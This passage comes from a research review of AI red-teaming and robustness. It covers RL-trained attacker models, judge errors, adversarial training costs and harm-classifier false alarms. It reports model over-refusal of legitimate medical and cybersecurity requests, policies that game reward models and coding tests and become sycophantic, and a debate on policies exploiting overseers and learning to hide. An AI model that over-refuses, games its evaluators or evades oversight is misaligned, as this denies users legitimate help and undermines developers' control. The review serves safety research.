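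The wording of red-teaming instructions also affects how many attacks succeed. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and gave each to the same attacker model, which produced 22,500 attacks. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Including examples was associated with more successes, and explicitly defining the harm with fewer. Developers may still want a definition, since a clear one should reduce disputes over labels. The attacker was a model, so people might respond differently, although the instructions had been written for people.

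### Training a language model to attack

A language model can write attacks far faster than a person. Ziegler and colleagues think their GPT-3 paraphrases helped because people judge examples faster than they write them. However, a model that only paraphrases gets no feedback on which of its attacks work.

Reinforcement learning adds that feedback. The attacker model receives a goal and writes several attacks, the target model responds to each, and a judge or program scores the results. In one common method, the trainer compares each score $r_i$ with the others in its group:

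$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average score and $s$ its standard deviation. Training makes attacks with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attacks succeed and score 1 while the rest score 0, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

The formula doesn't take into account whether the two successes are the same attack. Suppose one tactic works 30% of the time and another 20%, and that each round of training multiplies a tactic's share of the attacks in proportion to its success rate. Starting from equal shares, the first tactic accounts for about 98% of attacks after ten rounds. Because of this narrowing, which researchers call mode collapse, the defender rarely sees the second tactic in training, even though it still works 20% of the time.

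Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested six possible causes over 24 rounds of training and traced the collapse in attack diversity to this kind of success-only reward. New attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, so the reward favored staying close to known successes. Training the defender at the same time delayed the loss of diversity but did not prevent it. By round 12, attacks had kept 89% of their diversity on Tava's measure when the defender was also learning and 50% when it was frozen.

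*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at OpenAI, where the team trained an attacker with about as much compute as the company uses for reinforcement learning on its main models. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The team then trained it against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single attack worked on all of them. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses.

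### Rewards for novelty

Another remedy is to pay the attacker for being different. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists several earlier versions, including a "curiosity" bonus for new attacks and a search that keeps the best attack of each type. OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) multiplies four scores:

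$$R=R_{\text{success}}\times R_{\text{example}}\times R_{\text{diversity}}\times R_{\text{length}} .$$

The second score measures similarity to an example of the intended kind of attack, and the third rewards differences from the attacker's earlier attempts. Because the scores are multiplied, a novel attack that fails gets no reward, and a successful attack with a diversity score of 0.1 gets at most a tenth of the full reward. If the scores were added, the attacker could get rewarded for novel but harmless nonsense. The length score became necessary because the attacker had learned to make its attacks look more diverse by adding arbitrary text.

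A policy can exploit a novelty reward, as it can other learned or automatic scores. *PIPETTE* (2026) finds that attackers can satisfy such rewards by rewording a few strategies, while their coverage of unseen attacks stops improving. Its method rewards an attack for using a strategy that is missing from a dictionary of strategies, and keeps updating the dictionary so that the attacker cannot keep earning the reward for the same discovery.

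*CoFiBreak* (2026) rewards variety in strategy as well as in content, and found 1.6 to 2 times as many successful strategies as the strongest earlier method. One training run cost about $24 in fees for the OpenAI models that judged the attacks. But those judges work from a fixed list of strategies, so the reward cannot account for new ones that emerge during training.

Novelty rewards can also make training unstable. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity term slightly reduced success on the kinds of target used in training but raised it on unfamiliar kinds. When the researchers added the same term to the settings that had worked best without it, training collapsed, and they could not explain why.

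### People against machines

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared automated and manual attacks. According to the summary in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), the data covered 214,271 attempts by 1,674 participants on 30 challenges, and automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. Automation did best on tasks that required systematic search, while people sometimes did better on tasks that required a new idea. Participants who write their own attack software may be more skilled to begin with, which could explain some of the gap.

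Nasr and colleagues got the opposite result. Human participants and the automated search attacked the same defence in 29 scenarios. The humans succeeded in all 29 and the search in 69%. A scenario counted as a human success if any participant succeeded, so the comparison is between a group of people and one program.

By July 2026, automated attackers had improved. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios that differed from its training tasks, taken from the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues. A general model, GPT-5.5, roughly matched the human attackers with a single attempt per scenario. GPT-Red, which could test its attacks on the target and revise them, did much better than the humans. But the comparison used average success rates, so it reveals little about the best human attackers. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may still find kinds of attack, or whole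 scenarios, that GPT-Red would not generate.

The evidence therefore favours automated methods for producing many working attacks of known kinds, but a large crowd of people is still hard to replace for finding new kinds.

### Who decides that an attack worked

People labelled every adversarial example in Redwood's project, including the paraphrases that GPT-3 wrote. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning produces too many attempts for people to label, so a program or another model has to judge whether each one succeeded.

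Programs work well for checking whether an attack succeeded when the failure is an action. In most of the scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues built, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the final reply concealed it. Wallace and colleagues also used programmatic checks for many prompt-injection tasks. It is harder to write a program that checks whether a text is harmful, so for those cases Wallace and colleagues scored how close the target's answer came to a maximally harmful one, and filtered out attacks that scored well without extracting anything new. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacker sometimes raised its automatic score without defeating the defence, and checked every reported success by hand.

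When a learned judge supplies the label, a false positive puts a harmless exchange into the training data as a harmful one, and the defender learns to refuse things it should allow. A false negative keeps a successful attack out of the data. It also earns no reward, so training steers the attacker's search away from the judge's blind spots, as in Adv-RM.

False successes also become a larger share of the data as the defender improves. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of successful attacks and mislabels 5% of failed ones as successes. If 100 of 1,000 attacks succeed, the data will contain 90 real successes and 45 false ones. If only 10 of 1,000 succeed after the defender is retrained, it will contain 9 real successes and about 50 false ones. About 85% of the new "adversarial examples" are then mistakes, even though the judge is as accurate as before. Training an attacker on the judge's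 verdicts makes this worse, because the attacker learns to produce attacks that the judge mislabels.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how judge errors affect published attack results. An attack usually counts as successful if the judge flags any of its outputs, so an attack that produces many outputs has many chances of a false alarm. The paper corrects each success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful. In one case, the correction moved an attack that draws many samples from best to worst. Collecting several flagged outputs per request, instead of stopping at the first, made the measurements more reliable.

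*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes experiments in which edits to an LLM judge's grading instructions skewed its preferences. Models trained on those preferences picked up the bias, and their behaviour also shifted on subjects the edits had not targeted.

People checking a random sample of the judge's verdicts would easily find attacks that it wrongly marked as successful. The successful attacks it missed are harder to find, because they are among the far more numerous attacks that it marked as failures.

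### Whether one source protects against another

Training on a fixed collection of attacks protects poorly against new ones. Three of the defences Nasr and colleagues retested had used such training. One had a reported attack success rate of 2% in a standard test, which an adaptive search raised to 96%. The other two failed in every case the team tried. Paraphrasing does little to widen a collection. When Tamber and colleagues trained their text-scoring models on paraphrases, the gains were weak and inconsistent, and rerankers became easier to fool with some kinds of edit.

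*CHASE* (2026) trained a defender on attacks that a model had discovered through reinforcement learning, without starting from templates. This defender resisted other families of attack better than one trained on fixed templates. Many earlier studies could not have shown such a difference because they trained and tested on the same family of attacks.

In *Active Attacks* (2025), models trained on the proposed method's varied attacks blocked attacks from other automated methods, while models trained on the other methods' data usually let through more than 30% of the proposed method's attacks. Both papers tested the method they were proposing, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

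Which model is attacked matters as well as who or what attacks it. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on every model in their contest. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had broken the weak Qwen model never worked on Opus. Training on attacks collected from an easily fooled model may therefore improve a more robust one very little, which is another reason to keep attacking the latest version.

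The largest test of machine-made data so far is OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which trained on attacks from GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the 2025 contest against it, and none succeeded after they corrected one grading error. However, people had developed those attacks against earlier models. In their harder tests, which included GPT-Red's strongest attacks and whole categories of task left out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute attacked GPT-5.6 directly and succeeded, though they used jailbreaks, and the model had mainly trained against prompt injections.

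## What hardening costs in accuracy, false alarms and compute

Adversarial training can make a model perform worse on ordinary inputs. Attacked examples take up part of the training, and the model may stop using features that help on unaltered inputs but are easy for an attacker to change. Image classifiers have the longest record of this effect and some of the largest losses.

### Image classifiers since 2017

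Mądry and colleagues made adversarial training standard with results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that a classifier sorts into ten classes. Their attacker could change each colour value in a photograph by up to 8 steps out of 255. Adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered test photographs from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the adversarially trained network's accuracy under the strongest attack was 45.8%. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%.

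The method also used far more compute. The CIFAR-10 training ran a seven-step attack on the current network before each update, so an update took about eight times as much compute as usual. Small networks trained against an attack this strong ended up giving the same answer for every picture, although they could learn the task with ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues explain that a boundary between classes that leaves room around every example is more complicated than one that only separates the examples, and so needs a larger network.

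Results have improved a good deal since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same four attacks on every entry. The most robust CIFAR-10 model, from 2024, correctly classifies 93.6% of clean photographs and 75.28% of attacked ones, while the 2017 network gets about 44% of attacked photographs right. The 2024 model's clean accuracy is still below the 99.5% reached by the best ordinary classifier.

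Part of that last gap exists because the best ordinary classifiers use better architectures. Bunzel therefore also compared each hardened model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. The hardened models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet (a large collection with a thousand classes) and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. For the ten CIFAR-100 models with an exact match, the loss was 14 points. Researchers had rarely published these comparisons, so readers often could not tell how much accuracy a model had lost through hardening.

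A defence that seems to have no drawbacks may not be working. An older copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, lists four published defences with clean accuracy between 89% and 94%, but all four score below 2% under its standard attacks.

Hardening also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten robust CIFAR-10 models against several kinds of perturbation and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points between them. The gap arises because each kind of attack has a different limit. Training like Mądry's changes each colour value by at most 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another common rule limits only the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squares) to 0.5, so an attacker can change a single value by half its range, 16 times as far as in training. Larger changes of the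 kind used in training can also succeed, and the accuracy of Mądry's digit classifier dropped sharply once changes were slightly larger than those it had trained on.

### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

According to Bunzel, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that hardening a model unavoidably reduces its accuracy, even with ideal training.

Suppose a classifier must choose between two classes, +1 and −1. It has one strong clue, which equals the right answer 95% of the time, and 10,000 faint clues. Each faint clue is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 0.03 towards the right answer. The average of the faint clues has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will learn to use that average.

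An attacker who moves every clue by 0.06 shifts the average of the faint clues from 0.03 on the right side to 0.03 on the wrong side, and the classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong clue hardly changes, so a classifier that uses only that clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, but its clean accuracy is almost five points lower. No amount of extra data would recover those points unless the classifier used the faint clues again.

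A second analysis from 2019, by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues, splits the error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{attacked}}=R_{\text{clean}}+R_{\text{boundary}} .$$

Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly until an attacker alters them. Mądry's network had a clean error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5%, compared with 6.4% and 18.3% for the best model on the leaderboard. Both errors have fallen, so the field as a whole has not had to trade one for the other, although there may still be a trade-off within any single model.

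The main reply to the view that accuracy and robustness must conflict is that robust classification takes more data to learn. The older RobustBench leaderboard has a nearly clean comparison between two models with the same architecture from the same 2020 paper. The model trained without extra images scored 85.29% on clean photographs and 57.14% under attack, while the one trained with them scored 91.10% and 65.87%. Since extra data raised both scores, it is hard to reconcile these results with a strict conflict, at least at these levels of accuracy.

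Photographs also differ from the made-up example because people usually see the same object after a photograph is altered, so at least one classifier, human vision, is both accurate and robust to such changes. The loss in accuracy would then reflect how hard a robust rule is to learn with present data and networks. On ImageNet, the average hardened model trailed the best ordinary one by 25 points in 2019 and by 13.7 in 2024. Better architectures and training methods probably explain much of this narrowing. Extra data can't, since 29 of the 30 ImageNet models used none.

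The reply is convincing about the principle, but robust models still usually lose accuracy. Very few in Bunzel's comparison are more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, and none by more than 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the robust system closest to the best ordinary classifier is still 4.3 points less accurate, and it mixes a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

### False alarms when harm is rare

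In a harm classifier, lost accuracy appears partly as false alarms, and their burden depends on how rare harmful requests are. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $f$ the false positive rate and $r$ the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches. For every harmful request it blocks, it also blocks

$$\frac{f\,(1-\pi)}{r\,\pi}$$

harmless ones. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful and the classifier catches all of them. A false positive rate of 0.38%, roughly the added refusals of Anthropic's first deployable classifiers, then blocks about 380 harmless requests for each harmful one. The 0.05% of its 2026 system blocks about 50. Even with the better system, 98% of the blocked requests are harmless. If the classifier catches only half of the harmful requests, both ratios double.

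At 100 million requests a day, such a service would receive 1,000 harmful requests. The older classifier would block 380,000 harmless requests each day, and the newer one 50,000. The ratio of harmless requests blocked to harmful requests received depends as much on the assumed base rate as on the classifier. If only one request in a million is harmful, the ratio rises from 380 to 3,800 for the older classifier and from 50 to 500 for the newer one. Nobody outside the companies knows the true base rate.

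Whether the ratio is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrongful refusal does and how much a correct one prevents. If a wrongful refusal wastes five minutes of somebody's time, 380 of them waste about 32 hours. Most people would accept that loss to interrupt a serious attempt to build a chemical weapon. The loss is much harder to justify for blocking a request to find a software bug that several other models would also find, which was the situation Anthropic described after Amazon's bypass of Fable 5.

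The average false-alarm rate also hides which users are affected. If 1% of a service's traffic concerns biology and all the false alarms fall there, a rate of 0.05% over all traffic means that 5% of biology questions are wrongly refused. A biologist could run into this every day, while a writer or accountant might never see it.

### Biologists and security researchers

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released with an unusually wide blocking margin, shows how uneven false alarms can be. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested it and three other models on eight sets of medical and biological questions, scoring answers against fixed keys and counting refusals separately. On the text questions, the other three models refused at most 0.4%. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of MedQA, which is modeled on the US medical licensing exam,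 and 20% of PubMedQA, which asks about published research abstracts. It also refused 41.5% of a set of questions about tissue images.

The questions Fable 5 refused were not especially hard. It refused or wrongly answered 258 MedQA questions, and the other three models had all answered 215 of these correctly. When it answered, it was right 96.6% of the time. Of the questions it refused, 92.3% came from the basic-science part of the exam, compared with 45.1% of those it answered. This pattern fits a classifier that blocks by subject matter, since basic biology is where ordinary medicine most resembles weapons research.

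It is harder to explain why Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases in RareBench, which lists a patient's symptoms and asks for the ten most likely rare diseases. Okonkwo and colleagues suspected that the prompt, which cast the model as a clinical support system, might be the cause, but the model still refused 90.7% of those cases with a plainer prompt. They found that refusals varied most with the source of the cases and were nearly universal for inherited metabolic disorders in children, but the model could refuse one patient's case and answer another's with the same diagnosis.

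Anthropic had said that Opus 4.8 would answer blocked requests in place of Fable 5. None of the 1,945 refusals showed any sign of this in these tests, which used Anthropic's API. Many refusals returned only empty text to the calling software. The questions came from exams and research collections, so results might be better or worse for real clinicians. The study also predates Fable 5.1 and its adjusted safeguards.

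Security researchers face a similar problem because defenders have to discuss attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) uses 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague or evasive answers as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests to make a system more secure and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, but no requests to read logs. These refusals came from the models' own training, not from separate classifiers.

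Prompts that mentioned authorization, such as by saying the user was on the defending team, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the rest. When Campbell and colleagues removed those statements from the same prompts, the rate fell to 13.7%. A model can't check such a claim, and an attacker can make it too, so ignoring it would be reasonable. Refusing more often because of it penalizes honest users for giving context. Checking identity outside the conversation, as Anthropic does for the vetted users of Mythos 5, avoids the problem but leaves out students and anyone else without institutional backing.

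Particular words explained only part of the refusals. The models refused prompts with terms such as "exploit" 2.7 times as often as other prompts, but a statistical model given only these terms and the authorization statements predicted refusals little better than chance (an AUC of 0.57, where 0.5 is chance). One given a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning reached 0.83. The models seem to react to a general resemblance to attacks, so a developer can't fix the refusals by taking a few words off a list. A more promising fix is to train on many harmless examples close to the forbidden topic, as Anthropic did with ordinary chemistry.

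Campbell and colleagues, like Moussouris, object that refusals burden defenders more than attackers, who can choose a model without safeguards. Refusals burden automated defence software even more, because it may not be able to rephrase a refused request.

### Reward models and judges

In published results, hardening reduces accuracy much less for reward models and language-model judges than for image classifiers. Each row of the table compares a hardened evaluator with one trained the same way but without the adversarial examples.

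| Hardened evaluator | Test of ordinary accuracy | Without hardening | With hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM, 8 billion parameters | RewardBench | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Tamber's combined recipe, 3 billion | Average of two preference tests | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| Tamber's combined recipe, 8 billion | Average of two preference tests | 66.9% | 67.8% |
| Master-RM judge, 7 billion | VerifyBench | 95.0% | 94.5% |
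| Master-RM judge, 7 billion | VerifyBench, harder version | 82.5% | 84.4% |

The changes in accuracy range from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 1.9. An accuracy of 84% on 3,000 test pairs has a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way, so most of these differences could be noise. Stronger training did not clearly reduce accuracy more, either. When Tamber and colleagues hardened the smaller reward model against typos and word edits at three strengths, its average accuracy was 62.7%, 63.0% and 63.6%, with the highest accuracy at the greatest strength.

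Hardening may have reduced these evaluators' accuracy only slightly because it made them only slightly more robust. Mądry's method trains an image classifier on a new attack for every photograph, whereas Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 adversarial pairs to the training data for Adv-RM. Simple text edits still fooled Tamber's combined 3-billion-parameter model on more than 60% of prompts. HARVE, which edits a reward model's output weights, had a stronger effect on the patterns it targeted and made some models worse on the patterns it did not target.

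The benchmarks may also be poor at detecting a loss of accuracy. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that reward models scoring 95% or more on RewardBench degrade badly when the same answers are reworded or reformatted without changing which one is better. Changing only the format of mathematical answers could lower accuracy from above 95% to 73%, and some changes pushed it below chance. A hardened model that loses half a point on the original benchmark but keeps its accuracy on the reworded version is the better judge of real answers, though the standard score would rank it lower. *reWordBench* reduced the problem by penalizing models during training for scoring a text and its paraphrase differently. This also helped against kinds of change that the training had not included, whereas the image classifiers usually did not gain such protection.

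For reward models, the clearer drawback of hardening is the extra compute, which tripled the total for Adv-RM. A developer uses that extra compute once per reward model, whereas a deployed classifier uses compute on every request, although Anthropic's probe has reduced that to a small amount.

### What scale buys

Larger models and budgets might reduce these drawbacks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a study led from FAR.AI, tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tasks were binary classifications, such as spotting spam or choosing the more harmless of two chatbot conversations, so the team could count successful attacks without a judge. The attacks added a short string of tokens to text the model had classified correctly.

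Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, an attack that almost always fooled the smallest Pythia model fooled the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training worked at every model size. In each round, the team attacked the current model, added 200 new examples to a pool and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. Attack success on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and later rounds took it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute overall. Accuracy on clean text usually held steady or improved, unlike accuracy on clean images in image classifiers. A string of odd tokens in a fixed place is unlike normal writing, so a model can probably learn to ignore it without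 losing anything useful.

The team then compared the two sides' budgets. For each hardened model, they worked out how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. On logarithmic axes, the results lie roughly on a straight line, which means that

$$C_{\text{attack}}\propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s} .$$

The slope $s$ was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gains when both sides double their compute. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much compute for adversarial training would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much. The slope was even lower against an attack that the training had not included.

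Howe and colleagues nevertheless think defenders could win in the long run. For a given amount of defence, an attacker needs more compute against a larger model. If this trend continues as models grow, attacking will eventually take more compute than defending.

This is an extrapolation, and part of the effect is less reassuring than it sounds. All the attacks run the target model many times, so a larger target automatically takes more compute to attack, but the defender needs the same extra compute per run to serve every ordinary user. The calculation also covers only an attack on a single text, while the compute used to find a universal jailbreak is spread over many requests and users.

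An attacker can also change the attack instead of using a larger budget. Training against adversarial strings at the end of a text protected larger models fairly well against strings placed 90% of the way through, but it did not reliably protect models of any size against strings placed at the beginning. The budget comparison therefore describes an attacker who only scales up a familiar attack.

Later work mostly agrees with the less hopeful findings. Tamber and colleagues also found that larger reward models were not reliably more robust, and that a longer search broke a hardened retriever far more often. KataGo provides a rough check outside language. Its training compute almost doubled between the 2022 network and the May 2024 one, while the total compute used for the successful cyclic adversary rose about 1.65 times. That implies a slope somewhat below 1, but it rests on only two points,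 and attacks that need less compute may exist.

Testing Howe and colleagues' long-run prediction requires measuring how the remaining failure rate changes with compute in much larger models. OpenAI has come closest with GPT-5.6, which it trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but it has not published that measurement.

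## How robust an evaluator must be for training, filtering and irreversible decisions

How much an evaluator should be hardened depends on how easily its mistakes can be corrected. A developer who finds that a policy has exploited a reward model can retrain the reward model and discard the policy's most recent training updates. A company whose harm classifier misses a jailbreak has already given out a harmful answer, but it can patch the classifier before the attacker gets many more. If an evaluator wrongly approves an irreversible action, such as publishing a model's weights, retraining the evaluator won't undo the action.

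| Use of the evaluator | Who looks for its errors | How developers find out | What one error usually does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal, as with Adv-RM | The policy, at every training step | The score rises while sampled answers get worse | Wastes part of a training run |
| Filter, as with Anthropic's classifiers | Outsiders with time to spare | Logs, flags and bug reports | Lets out some harmful answers |
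| Irreversible decision | Possibly the system under judgement | Often from the damage | Causes whatever loss the decision risked |

### The dispute over exploits in training

After the attacks on KataGo, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, one of the attackers, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that most plans for aligning a powerful AI system depend on "helpers", other models that train or check it. He knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. When a helper's score is the training signal, training rewards the main system for exploiting the helper's errors. Gleave therefore expected even an unsophisticated main system to find them, since the search methods that find adversarial examples are often much simpler than the networks they fool.

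He rated several plans by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper. His overall risk rating for reinforcement learning on a reward model was high, because the incentive is high. He gave a low to medium rating to imitation learning, which trains a model to copy human demonstrations but can hardly take it past human performance. These ratings are his judgements rather than measurements.

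Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied in the forum discussion that a weak reward model mainly lowers sample efficiency, so developers need more human judgements to reach the same result. Companies collect new comparisons as the policy changes. If the policy finds an exploit, the bad answers reach human raters, who mark them down, and the next reward model stops overrating them. The reward model therefore only has to be right about what the current policy writes until the next batch of comparisons arrives. A KL penalty helps by limiting how far the policy moves between batches.

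Greenblatt added that a policy doesn't need to be clever to exploit a reward model, so the problem should appear early. Companies would then have strong commercial reasons to fix it. Sample efficiency also seemed to be improving as models grew. Even if exploits persisted, he expected them to make the product less useful, not dangerous.

In the Adv-RM experiments, Bukharin and colleagues got about 80 useful training steps from an ordinary reward model and two to three times as many from one hardened by adversarial training. If every new reward model lasted equally long, a run of 10,000 steps would need 125 ordinary reward models, or between 42 and 63 hardened ones. Hardening would then save labels and computing, but a developer could instead collect more labels.

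Gleave accepted much of this for ordinary training with fresh human feedback. At worst, he wrote, the policy would bounce from one exploit to the next and be useless but probably not dangerous. He disagreed about how many human labels this would take. If people have to correct most exploits one at a time, the number of labels might grow exponentially instead of linearly. The reward model would then save no labels, and developers might as well train the policy directly on human feedback. Deliberate adversarial training leaves models vulnerable, and he saw no reason why accidental adversarial training, in which the policy happens to find errors and raters happen to correct them, should do better.

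He also expected the cost to rise. He thought today's reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that a model already acquired from human text. Teaching it to do much better than people would take many more training steps, which would require either far more human labels or much heavier reliance on a reward model that the policy can exploit.

### What the sample-efficiency reply assumes

Greenblatt acknowledges that his reply depends on human raters being hard to fool, even if the reward model isn't. Raters can notice the crude exploits that Bukharin's team found, such as text without punctuation, but they can't be relied on for work that people cannot judge. For such work, researchers propose scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, but a policy might fool both the helpers and the people. Gleave suggested that an overseer could learn to answer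 "I don't know" whenever a person would, including on adversarial examples, and leave those cases to a slower process. Recognizing adversarial examples is also an unsolved problem, though he thought it was probably easier than full robustness.

Retraining also has to correct the evaluator's errors as fast as the policy finds new ones. KataGo's developers could retrain it against each known attack, but variants of those attacks still beat it, which suggests that some errors take many corrections to remove. However, those attackers were trained only to beat KataGo, whereas a policy in ordinary training usually has a KL penalty that limits how far it can move from its starting behavior in search of errors.

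Finally, the policy must not do lasting harm when it exploits the reward model during training. A chatbot in training writes text that nobody acts on, but a policy that can run code or use the internet while it trains might do damage that no later reward model can reverse.

Gleave worried that rewarding bad behaviour, even temporarily, could also do lasting harm to the policy by strengthening some part of it that works against its developers, and that later corrections might teach that part to hide instead of removing it. Greenblatt doubted that occasional training on odd exploits would change much about how a model behaves elsewhere. Beigi and colleagues found some evidence against this, since a policy that they trained to game coding tests also became more sycophantic. But they trained it against a frozen reward model, without the regular human corrections that Greenblatt assumes.

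For chatbots whose answers people can check, Greenblatt seems to have the better case. Companies have trained chatbots on imperfect reward models for years, and the products have improved. Gleave's case is stronger for systems that do work their supervisors don't understand, where all three assumptions are in doubt.

### Updating the evaluator during training

*Cooper* (2025) compares a fixed reward model with one updated alongside the policy, which was trained to solve mathematics problems. With the fixed reward model, accuracy on the MATH500 test set fell from 58% to below 52% at around step 120, while average reward jumped to nearly 1.0, a sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model. With regular updates, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%.

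The updates therefore prevented a collapse but barely improved on the best accuracy under the fixed model. A developer who could measure accuracy could have stopped training at step 120 and lost almost no accuracy. This is possible in mathematics because the answers are known, but most chatbot requests have no separate measure of quality to show when to stop. Updating is therefore more valuable for those requests, but the labels for each update are also less reliable.

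A repaired evaluator may be reliable only for about as much optimization as the repair accounted for. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) learns a correction from feedback, adds it to a flawed reward function, and trains new policies from scratch on the result. The repaired rewards mostly still worked for these policies, and in a simulated pandemic longer training improved the policy. In a glucose-monitoring task, though, training for many more steps than the repair had used made the policy worse. The paper advises training later policies for the same number of steps as the repair used.

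The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that updating may not be enough if the policy and the evaluator settle into a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. The number of detected exploits would then fall, just as it would after a successful repair.

Gleave proposed a variation that addresses harmful behavior the policy has already learned. Developers would train the policy for a while, collect human feedback, update the overseer, and then restore an earlier saved version of the policy before continuing, discarding the version that learned the exploit. An attack can fool the overseer once, as long as the same attack doesn't work again. If the policies trained under the old and new overseers diverge, that is a warning of an exploit. The method uses more labels and computing than ordinary training, and it shares KataGo's difficulty that the second attack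 may be a close variant of the first.

### Limiting how hard the policy optimizes

Developers can also accept a weak evaluator and restrict how much the policy optimizes against it. The type of restriction matters. Suppose a model writes a certain harmful answer with probability $\varepsilon$, and the evaluator wrongly gives that answer its top score. Best-of-*n* sampling can choose the answer only if it turns up among the *n* samples, so

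$$\Pr(\text{harmful answer chosen})\le n\varepsilon .$$

If the original policy writes a harmful answer with probability $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, best-of-*n* sampling with *n* = 100 returns that answer with probability at most one in 10,000, however bad the evaluator is. A KL limit doesn't give comparable protection, because it restricts only the policy's average shift, and the whole shift can fall on one answer. Best-of-100 shifts the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of about 3.6. Reinforcement learning that shifted the policy by the same amount could, in the worst case, make it write the harmful answer about 30% of the time.

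Gleave recommended research on schemes like best-of-*n* for this reason among others, since Gao's team had found that it performs about as well as reinforcement learning while staying closer to the original model. But every answer takes *n* times as much computing. Gleave suggested training a model to imitate the chosen answers, which would reduce the computing but lose the strict guarantee, since the imitating model could make its own errors. The guarantee also weakens as *n* grows. At the 60,000 samples that Gao's team used, the same harmful answer could appear up to 6% of the time.

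### Filters and rapid response

A harm classifier faces many attackers, who can work for weeks and share what they find. The operator has advantages that a reward model's developer doesn't need: it can log attempts, close accounts and fix the classifier once somebody gets through. If attackers find $\lambda$ working jailbreaks a year, each yields $q$ harmful answers a day, and the operator needs $T$ days to notice and patch it, the number of harmful answers per year is

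$$N=\lambda\,q\,T .$$

If ten jailbreaks each produce 50 harmful answers a day, a 30-day patching delay results in 15,000 such answers, while a one-day delay results in 500. Hardening reduces $\lambda$ and faster patching reduces $T$. Halving either has the same effect on $N$.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well developers can patch a system after seeing very few attacks. They assumed that a slower check finds successful jailbreaks after the answers have gone out. A language model then writes 1,000 imitations of each jailbreak, aimed at other harmful requests, and the developers retrain the input classifier on the imitations and ordinary harmless queries. They set the threshold so that the system refuses about as often as before.

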